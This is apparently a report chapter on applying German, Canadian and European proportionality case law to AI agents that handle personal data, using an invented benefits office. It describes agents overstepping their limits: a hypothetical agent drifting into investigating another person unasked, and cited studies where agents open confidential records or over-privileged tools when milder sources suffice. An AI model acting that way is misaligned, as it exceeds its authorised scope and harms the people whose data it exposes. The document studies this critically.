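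The court concluded that the general rules on purpose limitation were too unclear, and too hard to apply to so much data, to make the interference noticeably less severe. It did not rule on whether Hesse complied with them. It said that safeguards such as separate datasets for separate purposes and access rights tied to a purpose could help if the law spelled them out.

The ministry's answer shows the risk of letting an agent decide what is relevant. An agent told to find undeclared partners can always give a reason why one more file might help, and the reason may well be true. Step 6 therefore needs a fact that is either present or absent. For example, the benefits office could require that the population register shows an adult at the address whom the claim form does not mention, instead of accepting that a file might be relevant.

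### Data that outlives its purpose

A purpose also has to end. The Federal Court's *Judgment and Reasons* (2016), a Canadian ruling usually cited as *X (Re)*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) intercepted communications under warrants, which inevitably caught people who had nothing to do with the threat. CSIS destroyed the content of communications it assessed as useless, but from 2006 it kept their metadata indefinitely and fed it into an analysis centre. According to Justice Noël, the centre's work revealed intimate details of the lives of people under investigation and drew links that no human could have found.

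CSIS did not properly inform the court about this for ten years. In 2011, it proposed what its lawyer called "minor changes" to the conditions in its warrants. One change inserted the word "content" into the rule on destroying information, so the rule no longer covered metadata. Justice Noël did not understand that CSIS was keeping other people's data indefinitely until he read a watchdog's annual report in January 2016. He held that CSIS had breached its duty of candour to the court.

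He also held that keeping the data was illegal. He decided the case under the statute that governs CSIS, so he did not apply the Canadian proportionality test. The statute lets the service collect information only "to the extent that it is strictly necessary", and he read this limit as covering retention too. Contact with a target does not by itself make someone a target. CSIS could keep such data for a short assessment period and then had to destroy it. CSIS (2016) accepted the decision and, while reviewing it, stopped all access to and analysis of the data.

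Justice Noël refused to restrict analysis in the same way. He said that once CSIS lawfully holds information about a threat, it may analyse it as thoroughly as it can. The German court disagrees, and its view is better for AI agents because most of what they reveal about people comes from the analysis. But the Canadian ruling is very useful for deciding what may be kept afterwards. If the benefits office's agent checks a household, finds no partner and deletes the file, but keeps a note that a man with a different surname lives there, the office has repeated CSIS's mistake on a small scale. The deletion rule has to cover notes, match results and anything else the agent derived.

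Laws that let an authority keep data for later can also be found unconstitutional in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) concerned a 2017 statute meant to implement the 2016 rules. The court found the statute's power to retain data partly unconstitutional, according to its press release, *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024).

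### A bad and a good purpose statement

A bad statement for the benefits office might read: "To protect the integrity of the benefits system by using AI to analyse all available data on claimants' households." The first half is too broad, for the reason McLachlin gave. The second half describes a method, and Canadian courts do not accept an objective that merely describes the chosen means. It would also bias the necessity test, because Option A, the letter to every claimant, would automatically fail for not analysing all available data.

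A good statement leaves the method open. It says what the office wants to know, about whom, what will happen with the answer and when the agent must stop:

| Field | Entry for the invented office |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the claimant live with a partner whose income affects the benefit? |
| Reason | To pay the right amount in the current benefit period |
| People | The claimant and any other adult at the same address |
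| Use of the answer | A caseworker asks the claimant before changing any payment |
| Excluded uses | Prosecution, debt collection, other people's benefits, judging honesty |
| Stopping point | The agent reports "unclear" if the permitted sources do not settle the question |
| Deletion | Notes on households without a discrepancy on the same day; all other notes when the caseworker closes the case |

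A program can check most of these fields. It can refuse to send the answer to the debt collection team, and it can delete notes on time. But it cannot reliably tell whether a sentence in the agent's notes concerns the question, so a person should read a sample of the notes.

The stopping point matters most for an agent. Suppose the office had told it only to find out whether a claimant has an undeclared partner, using whatever it needs. The population register shows a man at the claimant's address. The agent cannot tell what their relationship is, so it opens his benefit file to see whether he describes himself as single. The file shows that he receives housing support for a flat across town, so the agent checks the water use there, decides that the flat is empty and notes that he may be committing fraud. Each step follows sensibly from the last, but the agent is now investigating a different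 person for a different reason, and nobody at the office decided that it should.

Provenance labels alone would not have prevented all of this. The same office had collected the man's file for the same task of calculating benefits, so the agent could have opened it under step 3. Opening it was debatable, since the file might have helped answer the question, but the rest was clearly outside the purpose. With the statement above, the agent would have reported "unclear", and a caseworker would have asked the claimant who the man was.

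This drift is also a legal problem under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, an article for privacy professionals, Webber points out that agents reuse context and recombine data from many systems, and can easily go beyond the purposes an organisation has told people about. The organisation may then need a different legal basis and have to inform people again. Webber recommends narrow rules, such as limiting a support agent to contact details and recent transactions relevant to the request.

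Drift can continue from one task to the next if the agent remembers what it found. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, lists excessive retention and failure to separate an agent's memories as threats to personal data. At the benefits office, the note about the empty flat could turn up months later when the agent calculates the man's own benefit, and by then it would look like an ordinary fact from the file.

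The office may have good reasons to investigate him, or to use the agent against fraud in general. It can do so by writing a new purpose statement, with a new date and the approver's name, and answering the four questions again. The agent may suggest a new statement, but it may not rewrite its own purpose while it works.

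## Testing whether the inference is accurate enough to help

*R. v. Oakes*, the case behind the Canadian test, was about a bad inference. According to the legal magazine LawNow, police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Once the prosecution proved he possessed the drug, section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act required the court to presume he meant to traffic in it. He faced up to life imprisonment unless he could prove otherwise.

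The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that curbing drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right. But someone with a small amount of a drug may well intend to use it, and the court called it "irrational" to infer an intent to traffic from possession of a small amount alone. Section 8 therefore failed the rational connection (suitability) test, and Oakes was convicted only of possession.

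An agent makes a similar leap when it reads "second adult registered at this address" and writes "partner". The office can prove the registration, but that doesn't establish the relationship the office would like to know about.

### How little courts usually require

Few Canadian laws have failed this step since. *Rational Connections*, Mathen's article for the judgment's 25th anniversary, found that the requirement soon became easy to meet, even for other laws that made defendants disprove a presumption. One exception was a 2002 case in which the government argued that taking away prisoners' votes would teach them to respect the law. The majority thought it was more likely to weaken their respect.

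The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Downey and Reynolds* (1992) is closer to the benefits office's situation because it concerned an inference from living together. Under the Criminal Code, courts had to presume that anyone who habitually lived with a prostitute was living off the proceeds, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Four of the seven judges upheld the presumption, which allowed prosecutors to pursue pimps without making frightened women testify. Justice McLachlin dissented. Mathen recounts that she wanted the proven fact to make the presumed fact "likely", and objected that this presumption could catch many kinds of innocent people.

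The German standard is at least as low. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police forces across Germany searched for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they act. A Moroccan student in Duisburg challenged the search in North Rhine-Westphalia, which led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006). Universities, registration offices and the national register of foreigners had given the police about 5.2 million records. Software searched these for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from a country on a list of mainly Muslim countries. It found 11,004 matches, about one record in 475.

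Together, the German states sent nearly 32,000 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other data, such as lists of people with pilot licences. By the time the court ruled, the search had not identified any sleepers.

The court nevertheless considered this kind of profiling suitable. It said a law only has to be "conducive" to its aim, and does not fail merely because it affects very many people and yields useful information in comparatively few cases. The judges applied this standard to the 1990 statute that authorised profiling in general, so the poor results of one search did not matter at this step. The student won at the balancing step, where the court did consider the prospects of success.

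The judgment also helps explain why the search found nobody. Sleepers supposedly behave like everyone else, so the police had to use criteria that fitted thousands of ordinary students. The court treated this as making the interference more severe, but it is also a good reason to doubt that the search could work. A suitability test that examined the actual tool would have raised that doubt before anyone handed over 5.2 million records.

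Canadian law contains a stricter standard that an organisation could borrow. In *Chaoulli v. Quebec* (2005), a case about private health insurance, three Supreme Court judges said a law must have a "real connection, on the facts" to its goal. They were applying a different section of the Charter, and the dissenting judges objected that this was no longer a test of mere rationality. Legislatures often have to act before anyone knows whether a law will work, which is a reason to be lenient with them. That reason applies less to an office that can first test its agent on a sample of households.

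### Why a tool that is usually wrong can pass

Under option D, the invented benefits office's agent reads the population register, water data and public posts. Suppose it finds 800 of the 1,000 claimants with an undeclared partner and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared partner | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No undeclared partner | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
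| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are correct, or about 14%, even though the tool finds 80% of the cases and clears 95% of everyone else. Claimants without an undeclared partner outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces far more flags than there are real cases.

The supplier could truthfully advertise about 95% accuracy, since the agent classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 claimants correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. Anyone assessing the tool should therefore check what share of its flags are correct and how many cases it misses.

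Option D would still pass the German test easily because it would help the office pay the right amounts. Caseworkers would find 800 undeclared partners using the agent's list, compared with about 58 if they picked 5,750 claimants at random.

Whether the inference would survive the reasoning in *Oakes* depends on what the office does with a flag. If a caseworker only asks the claimant about the household, being right one time in seven may be enough. If the office cuts the payment unless the claimant can prove that she has no partner, the flag works like the presumption against Oakes, and about six in seven flagged claimants would have to disprove a false inference.

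A passage of *Oakes* on the website of the legal research company Alexi quotes a stricter American rule, under which a presumption in criminal law is irrational unless the presumed fact is "more likely than not" to follow from the proved one. The rule does not bind a benefits office, but it is a sensible minimum for any inference the office wants to treat as fact. To meet it while still finding 800 cases, the agent would have to cut its rate of false flags from 5% to about 0.8%.

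Ontario once did something similar without software. According to LEAF, a women's rights organisation that intervened in the later court case, the province used to treat two people as spouses for social assistance once they had lived together for three years. In 1995, it began to presume that a man and a woman were spouses as soon as they moved in together, unless they could prove otherwise, so single parents could lose their benefits. OJEN's *Top Five 2002*, a summary for schools, reports that Ontario's Court of Appeal found that the new definition unjustifiably discriminated against women on the basis of sex and marital status.

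### What a serious test would demand

The error rates for option D are invented, so a real office would have to measure its own. The most useful guide to what it should measure is *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026). It proposes that an institution justify what it claims to know about someone before using that claim to justify how it treats them. This proposal builds on an Indian Supreme Court judgment about privacy and requires much more than German or Canadian courts do at this step.

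An inference can be tested for three kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether an output means what the institution says it means. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, and external validity concerns whether that evidence still applies to the people and circumstances in which the institution will use the system. For example, a model may correctly predict that a job applicant will leave within a year, and managers may read this as a sign of poor diligence. The construct validity of that reading has not been established, because nobody has measured diligence.

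Testing an inference requires some way to check the attribute. Mukundan and colleagues give diabetic eye disease as a good case for software. The disease is visible in photographs of the retina, and researchers can compare the software's answers with those of ophthalmologists. "Partner" is also a reasonably good attribute to infer, provided that the benefit rules define it and a caseworker can ask the people concerned. "Probably hiding something" is much worse, because the office has no way to find out whether it is true.

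Even when someone can check whether a person has an attribute, the data may be a poor basis for inferring it. For example, a water meter measures how much water a household uses, which doesn't show whether a resident is a husband or a lodger. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this "conceptual overfitting", where developers force a complicated concept onto data that represents it badly or has nothing to do with it. They argue against the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". They agree that rules based only on particular categories of data are inadequate, but worry that people who accept this belief will stop protecting those categories.

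The experiments in which agents identified anonymous writers are little evidence that an agent can infer whether someone is a lodger or a lover, because those agents were looking for a matching record that existed. Weak inferences can still be harmful. A false statement in someone's file can interfere with their rights as much as a true one, and it is harder to justify.

A better model does not necessarily solve the problem. Let *o* stand for everything the office has recorded about a household and *z* for the relationship it cannot see. Mukundan and colleagues write a model of both as:

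p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how often each pattern of records occurs, and q(z | o) is the probability the model assigns to each relationship, given those records. Changing q does not change p(o), so the records alone cannot show which q is right. Suppose 200 flats have identical register entries and water use. Under one model, couples live in 150 of them, and under another, couples live in 50. Both models fit the records perfectly, and more readings of the same kind would not show which is right. The office needs outside evidence, which it could get by asking a sample of the residents.

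The office can test the agent on old investigation files, where it already knows the answers, but these files cover only people whom someone chose to investigate. If investigators used to concentrate on one housing estate, the agent could score well by picking out the same estate, even if it is inaccurate for these claimants.

Test files can also include far too many people with an undeclared partner. Suppose the supplier tested the agent on 2,000 files, half of them from such people. With the same error rates as before, it would flag 800 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 94% of its flags would be right, compared with 14% among the office's actual claimants.

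The office should therefore run a pilot on its own claimants and check a random sample of the results. Checking 400 flags would give the share that are correct, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claimants would contain only about two missed cases. The pilot also interferes with people's privacy, so it needs its own justification. Mukundan and colleagues would allow a controlled evaluation with safeguards before anyone approves the tool for adverse decisions.

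An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the claimants without an undeclared partner share a home with another adult, such as a brother or a grown-up daughter. If the agent wrongly flags 20% of them and only 1.2% of the other 79,000, the overall rate is still 5%, but about four in five of the false flags fall on people who share a home, often because they cannot afford to live alone. The office should publish error rates for such groups, as well as for groups protected by discrimination law.

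Equal treatment has more than one statistical definition. Mukundan and colleagues cite a mathematical result about probability scores. If undeclared partners are more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score generally cannot be equally well calibrated for both groups and also average the same in both groups for people with the same true answer. The office has to choose which kind of equality matters more and explain its choice.

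A new model, a different population or a changed workflow should each trigger another test, and someone needs the authority to suspend the agent until that test is done. A new tool or data source should also trigger a test, because the agent may use it to reach the same conclusion in a different way. If the supplier updated the model and the rate of false flags rose from 5% to 7%, for example, the agent would wrongly flag another 1,980 people.

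A project can continue even if one of its inferences fails. Mukundan and colleagues recommend that an institution withdraw a claim that has no defensible meaning, and narrow or withhold one that lacks evidence. The office could replace "lives with an undeclared partner" with "the register shows an adult whom the claim form does not mention", which a caseworker can act on without guessing whether that adult is the claimant's partner.

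### Benefits that do not depend on the inference

A tool may also help for a reason unrelated to its inference. Mukundan and colleagues would let an institution count such a benefit if the institution has evidence for it and keeps it separate from benefits that depend on the disputed inference.

Suppose the invented office writes to 1,000 flagged claimants and 1,000 claimants chosen at random. In the flagged group, 140 report a partner and another 160 correct something else, such as their rent. In the random group, 10 report a partner and 90 correct something else. The flagged group's 70 extra corrections of other kinds are a real benefit, but they do not depend on the agent being right about anyone's partner. The agent may tend to flag files that are out of date.

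The office may count those corrections, but they support a different and milder inference, that the file probably contains an error. They cannot justify a note that says "partner". They also give the office a reason to test whether an agent could spot outdated files without looking at holiday photographs.

Some apparent benefits should not count. Once claimants hear that the office reads their posts, more of them may correct their details out of fear. The office would get those corrections even if the agent flagged people at random, so they are not evidence that its inferences are accurate. The Federal Constitutional Court also counts such fear as a harm.

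## Choosing the least intrusive way to reach the purpose

Option D passes the suitability test. The necessity test compares it with milder ways of finding undeclared partners. Sending letters to every claimant at the invented benefits office would reveal 350 of the 1,000 undeclared partners, while D finds 800. The result therefore depends on how much less effective a milder measure can be before judges stop treating it as an alternative. German, Canadian and Strasbourg judges differ on this.

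### Three versions of the test

In German law, a measure fails the necessity test only if a milder one would work equally well. In its 2023 judgment on police software, the Federal Constitutional Court addressed this test in one sentence, saying that automated analysis produces intelligence that "cannot be generated in an equally effective manner by other, less intrusive means".

This result was almost inevitable once the court had accepted the aim of finding information that would otherwise stay hidden in police files, because that information is what officers miss when they search by hand. A platform with fewer databases would have been less intrusive, but it would presumably have found less, so it would not have been equally effective either. The court did discuss such limits, but only at the balancing step.

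Canadian courts ask whether a measure falls within a range of reasonable alternatives. The most relevant case for AI is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), which concerned compulsory photographs for a facial recognition database. Alberta had put photographs on driving licences since 1974, but people with religious objections could get a licence without a photograph. About 450 people had such a licence, and 56% of them lived in Hutterian Brethren colonies, which are rural Christian communes.

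In 2003, the province abolished the exemption and began storing every licence photograph in the database. When someone renewed a licence, software compared the new photograph with the old one. When someone applied for a new licence, it searched the whole database to check that the applicant did not already have a licence under another name.

Members of the Wilson Colony believed that the Second Commandment forbade them from willingly having their photographs taken. Some of them had to drive for colony business. Alberta offered to let them carry a driver's licence in a sealed envelope, or to leave the photograph off the licence, but either way it wanted a photograph for its database. The colony proposed licences with no photograph taken, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". Two Alberta courts sided with the colony, but the Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three.

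Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the majority, said an alternative must achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", though not necessarily to exactly the same extent. She also warned courts not to accept an aim so exacting that no alternative could meet it. In theory, this test is more generous than the German one to the person whose right is at stake.

She nevertheless rejected the colony's proposal. The stamp might stop a thief who had stolen the licence itself, but not someone who assumed the holder's identity and produced a fake licence, because the database would contain no photograph to check it against. The colony argued that the extra risk would be small, since few people would ask for an exemption. McLachlin replied that the colony was still conceding some extra risk, so the argument could not help it at this step.

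That reply is hard to reconcile with her own test. If an alternative may fall somewhat short, it should matter that the shortfall is small. The difficulty arises because she had accepted the aim of minimising identity theft involving driving licences, and any exemption falls short of minimising it. Jackman Law's *2009 SCC 37*, a University of Toronto summary, interprets the majority as having considered only the alternatives that come closest to achieving the government's objective.

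Justice Abella, dissenting, thought that adding about 250 Hutterites to the database would achieve very little. The exemption had existed for 29 years without evidence of harm, and more than 700,000 Albertans were not in the database because they had no licence. McLachlin answered that the province was protecting its licensing system and did not have to prevent all identity theft. Justice LeBel, also dissenting, did not think courts should treat the government's objective as absolute, and he would have accepted an alternative that achieved it less completely.

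McLachlin had good reason to keep the steps separate. If no milder measure can reasonably achieve the aim, she said, a court should admit this and then ask whether the benefit is worth the harm, instead of quietly reducing the aim. An organisation can also keep the steps separate and still accept a milder measure that falls further short of the aim than she allowed, provided it records how far short.

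The benefits office can do this more easily than Alberta could, because it can count the cases that a milder option would miss. Every photograph missing from Alberta's database left a gap that a fraudster could use, so exemptions weakened the whole system. If the office misses an undeclared partner, it overpays one claimant, but its other checks still work.

### Strasbourg's lenient and strict versions

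The European Court of Human Rights often does not look for the least restrictive measure. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), a freedom of expression case, a campaign group wanted to run a television advertisement about the treatment of primates, but British law banned paid political advertising on television and radio. The group argued that the ban should not apply to campaigners outside election periods.

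The court said that the central question about such a general rule was whether the legislature had stayed within its margin of appreciation, not whether it should have chosen a less restrictive rule. The court considered how thoroughly Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. It upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, and Voorhoof (2013), in the case note *European Court of Human Rights*, called the judgment controversial. An office that configures an AI agent has a weak claim to the same latitude, because no parliament has debated which sources the agent may open.

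The European Court of Human Rights is much stricter about secret surveillance. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), it found a violation of Article 8 in a case about a Hungarian anti-terrorism unit that could watch people secretly with a minister's permission. The law allowed permission to cover a whole "range of persons", and the authorities did not have to show any connection between those people and a terrorist threat.

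The European Court of Human Rights held that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both in general, to safeguard democratic institutions, and in the particular operation, to obtain vital intelligence. The unit requesting surveillance had to give the minister reasons for each request, but the court found this insufficient. It held that the law should also have required supporting material, in particular facts that justified suspicion of the individual, so that the minister could judge whether the surveillance was necessary.

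A benefits office does not intercept calls, so judges might well review its agent under the more lenient approach. But claimants would not notice the agent reading their posts, just as people do not notice their calls being intercepted. Testing necessity twice also suits agents because they choose their sources again for every household. The office would first decide whether the scheme needs water data at all. A permission check, a software test that runs before the agent may open a source, would then determine whether there is a reason to open the water data for a particular household.

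### A procedure for comparing options

The three versions differ mainly in how much effectiveness an organisation must be willing to lose for the sake of privacy. In German law the answer is nothing, the Canadian test allows some loss without saying how much, and Strasbourg often does not ask. An organisation can turn this into a procedure by choosing a number:

1. Before any testing, state the largest acceptable loss compared with the most effective option.
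2. List the alternatives, including asking the person, using fewer sources, covering fewer people and combining milder measures.
3. Rank them by how intrusive they are.
4. Measure what each one achieves on the same random sample, and how many people it wrongly flags.
5. Choose the mildest option within the tolerance, and remove the agent's access to everything that this option does not need.

The order matters because an office that sees the results first can pick a tolerance that justifies the tool it already wanted. Organisations are most likely to cheat at the second step, perhaps without meaning to. If the only options they list are the full system and no system at all, they will always choose the full system.

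Asking the person belongs on every list of options, and it is usually, but not always, the least intrusive. Writing to someone to demand details of their love life may be more intrusive than checking the population register. The benefits office's options are easy to rank because option C uses everything that option B uses, and option D uses everything that option C uses.

The comparison also needs less information than a full accuracy test. The office only has to check the flags from each option and count the confirmed cases. It doesn't have to know the total number of undeclared partners.

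### Comparing the office's four options

Suppose the invented benefits office gets these results for its 100,000 claimants:

| Option | Undeclared partners found | People wrongly flagged | Extra wrong flags per extra case, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: letter to every claimant | 350 | 0 | – |
| B: population register | 600 | 900 | 3.6 |
| C: register and water use | 760 | 2,900 | 12.5 |
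| D: register, water use and public posts | 800 | 4,950 | about 51 |

Option A wrongly flags nobody because the claimants correct their own details. Option D finds the most cases, so the tolerance determines how far below 800 another option may fall:

| Loss allowed | Cases an option must find | Mildest option that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | D |
| 5% | 760 | C |
| 25% | 600 | B |

The letter alone would pass only if the office accepted a loss of more than 56%. Under the strict German version, which allows no loss, the most intrusive option passes because it finds the last 40 cases, and the office would have to rely on the balancing step to stop it. A tolerance of 25% seems reasonable here. Going from B to D finds 200 more cases but wrongly flags 4,050 more people, about 20 for each extra case.

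Each new source adds fewer cases than the last, with 600 from the register, 160 from the water data and 40 from the posts. *Structured Personalization* (2025), which studies how to select user data for AI agents, describes such diminishing returns as common. It defines data minimisation as choosing the smallest set of data that achieves a desired level of usefulness. Where returns diminish steadily, the simple method of repeatedly adding whichever item helps most is provably close to the best possible. The method breaks down when pieces of data depend on each other. For example, the agent cannot search someone's posts for mentions of a husband without also reading the ones about an illness.

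These figures assume that caseworkers check every flag. If they have time for only 1,500 checks, they can work through all of option B's flags and find 600 partners. If they instead checked 1,500 of D's 5,750 flags at random, they would find about 209. B would then be less intrusive and more effective, so D would fail even the German test. D might do better if the agent could put its most reliable flags first, but the office would have to show that the agent can do this.

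The office should also test combinations of the four original options. It could send the letter and then use the register only for claimants who have not reported a partner. If it found 60% of the remaining 650 cases through the register, as it does in the whole group, it would find 740 in total. That is only 20 fewer than it would find with option C, and at least 2,000 fewer people would be wrongly flagged. The real result would probably be worse, since someone who hides a partner from the office may also have the partner registered elsewhere, but this is easy to test.

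### How little data agents need

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models can often do a task with far less personal data than they receive. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, use nearly the same procedure as the one above. For each personal detail in a message, they choose whether to keep it, generalise it (from "New York" to "a city in the U.S.") or delete it. They then look for the combination *a* that solves this problem:

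maximise Priv(*a*), subject to Util(*a*) ≥ γ

Priv is the privacy that the combination gives, Util is how useful the model's answer remains, and γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. The search starts with the most heavily censored version of the message, restores details one step at a time, and stops at the first version that gives a useful enough answer.

The researchers tried this with nine models on 315 real chatbot messages and 218 medical and legal exam questions. On the chatbot messages, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details entirely and needed only 5.7% unchanged. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do without 19.3% and needed 69.7% unchanged. On the exam questions, GPT-4.1 could do without 98% of the personal details.

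These percentages would not apply to a benefits office. People put many details into chatbot messages that have nothing to do with their question, whereas an address matters a great deal when someone wants to know who lives there. The exam questions were also limited to those that every model had already answered correctly five times. A benefits office could still use the same method of removing a piece of data, running the task again and checking whether the result gets worse.

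Models are poor at predicting which option is least intrusive. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to choose in a single attempt which details to keep, most of their choices revealed more than the search had found necessary. They often generalised details that they could have deleted. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one source of the difficulty, the "semantic boundary problem", in which someone has to determine what data a request in ordinary language requires. The request "Find undeclared partners", for example, does not specify any database fields. An agent's judgement that it needs certain data is therefore weak evidence that the data is necessary.

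Data can also be cut after the agent has decided what to send. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's requests to outside services and rewrites them. In one example, a user wants to know the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital, and the agent sends the weather service the hospital's full name and address, although "New York, NY" would do. In a test of 307 requests from three older models, the program lowered a score for unnecessary disclosure by 81% to 92%, and every request remained valid. The score depends on the researchers' own weights for different kinds of data, so it is better for comparing methods than for measuring harm.

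Agents do not reliably choose the less intrusive source when one is available. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 55 invented tasks that each lacked one fact about the user. The agent could ask the user, consult a public page or open a confidential record such as a mailbox or medical file. All three sources gave the same answer, so opening the confidential record would have failed even the German test. The agents still opened it in 30% of completed runs.

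The rate rose to 45% when the user was unavailable. gpt-oss-120b, which had been the most careful model, went from 10% to 42% because it had mostly been asking the user. This matters for an office that relies on asking claimants, who may take two weeks to answer a letter. The agent has to be able to wait, and the office must not let it treat silence as permission to open another file.

Telling the agents to protect privacy and prefer the least intrusive source made almost no difference on average, and they still opened the confidential record in 29% of runs. When labels showed how intrusive each source was, the rate fell to 23%, and with both the labels and the instruction it fell to 15%. The agents apparently need to know both which source is less intrusive and that they should prefer it.

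*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often choose a tool with more access than they need, or switch to one after a temporary failure. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios with eight models and showed the models how much access each tool had. This reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. For most models, however, the information alone mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool until the ordinary tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool helped more, but even the best configuration completed only 51.1% of the scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. An office that has chosen option B should therefore remove the agent's access to the water data and posts, rather than ask it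 not to use them.

### Why better agents make milder options fail

Suppose a new model allows option D to find 950 undeclared partners instead of 800. Option B still finds 600, but that is now 37% fewer than the best option finds, up from 25%, so B no longer passes. Option C, which finds 20% fewer, becomes the least intrusive option within the tolerance. The office would have to start reading water meters even though the register works as well as before.

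The same thing happened in Hesse in a more extreme form, because no amount of manual work could match the software. If the test always compares less intrusive options with the best available tool, those options will look worse each time the tool improves.

A better model also improves the milder options to some extent, but a model that sees only the register cannot find a partner who is registered at another address. Inferences from posts and photographs improve more with a better model because these sources contain many more clues.

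The results of Zhou and colleagues show that greater capability can also help protect privacy. Each model had to match the quality of the answer it gave with all the personal details, and GPT-5 needed far fewer of those details than the smallest model did. The better model needed less data because the target was fixed. If the goal were instead to find out as much as possible, greater capability would be a reason to give the model more data.

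Better agents do not automatically use less data. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defined the minimum data for each of 1,182 tasks, including an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Ten older agents exceeded this minimum in 6.8% to 52% of cases, and those that completed more tasks tended to take more (a rank correlation of 0.82). But GPT-5.1 exceeded the minimum in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%, although they completed almost the same share of tasks.

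The benefits office should therefore decide what the purpose requires and then replace its percentage with a fixed target, such as finding at least 600 undeclared partners. Option B meets this target now and will still meet it if option D improves. A fixed target also protects people during testing. To calculate what is 25% below D, the office has to run D on real claimants and read their posts. With a target of 600, the office can test the letter, see that it finds too few partners, test the register and stop.

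An office could still set the target at 800 to get option D. McLachlin's warning about exacting aims applies here, so the office should have to explain why 600 would not be enough. It should repeat the comparison when a new model arrives, starting with the mildest option, because the new model may be able to find 600 partners with fewer fields from the register.

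## Grading how intrusive an inference is and setting the conditions for it

The invented benefits office could rank its four options only because each one includes everything in the one before. The ranking does not show whether even option B is mild enough to use, or what the office should have to know about a household before the agent goes further. The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with both problems in its 2023 judgment on police software by explaining what makes an analysis of personal data more or less severe and setting stricter conditions for the more severe kinds. The case was about the police, but bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*, a short commentary from a German research institute, argues that the ruling can also apply to other state authorities.

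### What raises and lowers severity

Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, sorts the court's factors by whether they concern the data, the processing or the resulting information.

An analysis becomes more intrusive as the amount of data grows, because much of the danger of electronic processing comes from handling more data than anyone could process by hand. The kind and source of the data also matter. A law can make an analysis less intrusive by excluding biometric data, for example. Other things being equal, an analysis is least intrusive when an authority uses data it collected itself, so a legislature can also make it less intrusive by excluding data from other authorities, intelligence services or social networks.

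The court also considered whose data the police analyse. The interference is milder if the law confines the analysis to suspects and their close contacts, and more severe if it includes people who gave the police no reason to look at them. Radio cell queries, in which the police obtain records of the phones connected to a particular mast, mostly catch people who happened to be nearby. The federal data protection commissioner told the court that each query delivers about 100,000 pieces of data. Two years' worth of data from these queries was accessible in Hesse.

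Some of the factors look technical. If officers have to add each file by hand, the software will in practice have less data than if it loads whole databases automatically. An internet connection and long retention periods both increase the amount of data. The court considered it a mitigating factor if the software finishes a comparison within seconds and the police take no action against anyone who does not match.

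The least intrusive method is a cross-check, in which someone enters a person's details and the software searches stored data for the same details. Each further step or link between databases makes the process more complex. A legislature can limit this complexity by setting how many steps the software may take before a human has to intervene.

An open search, at the other extreme, starts without a name or a known fact. The software looks for statistical peculiarities, links them with other data and may cast suspicion on people nobody had reason to investigate. The court considered this especially intrusive because nothing connects the people in the data with a danger until the search does. A method is also more intrusive if it often makes mistakes, is likely to discriminate, or produces results that nobody can retrace. In the last case, neither the person affected nor a supervisor can find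 and correct an error.

An analysis that identifies dangerous places is generally less severe than one that produces information about particular people. A result about a person is more severe if it reveals something especially private or reconstructs their habits over a long period. It is particularly severe if the software evaluates the person, for instance by rating how dangerous they are, instead of only reporting a match. A law can reduce severity by restricting what the police may do with a result. Secrecy increases severity because people cannot challenge something they do not know about.

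The court did not weight these factors, and Brodowski criticizes the balancing test as ambiguous. A cautious rule for agents is to grade an inference by its most severe feature and lower the grade only for a restriction that limits that feature. Letting only three caseworkers see a guess about a pregnancy does not make it much less intrusive, but blocking the agent's access to the posts it would use prevents the guess. This rule is stricter than the court's approach, which considers all the factors together, and it keeps anyone from justifying an open-ended search by adding a few minor safeguards.

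### Three levels of conditions

The court connected severity to two conditions: the threshold for interference and the importance of the interest that the police want to protect.

| Severity | What the court requires of the police | Possible equivalent for other agents (not from the court) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger and a particularly weighty interest | Specific facts about this person, and a threat to someone's life, safety or liberty |
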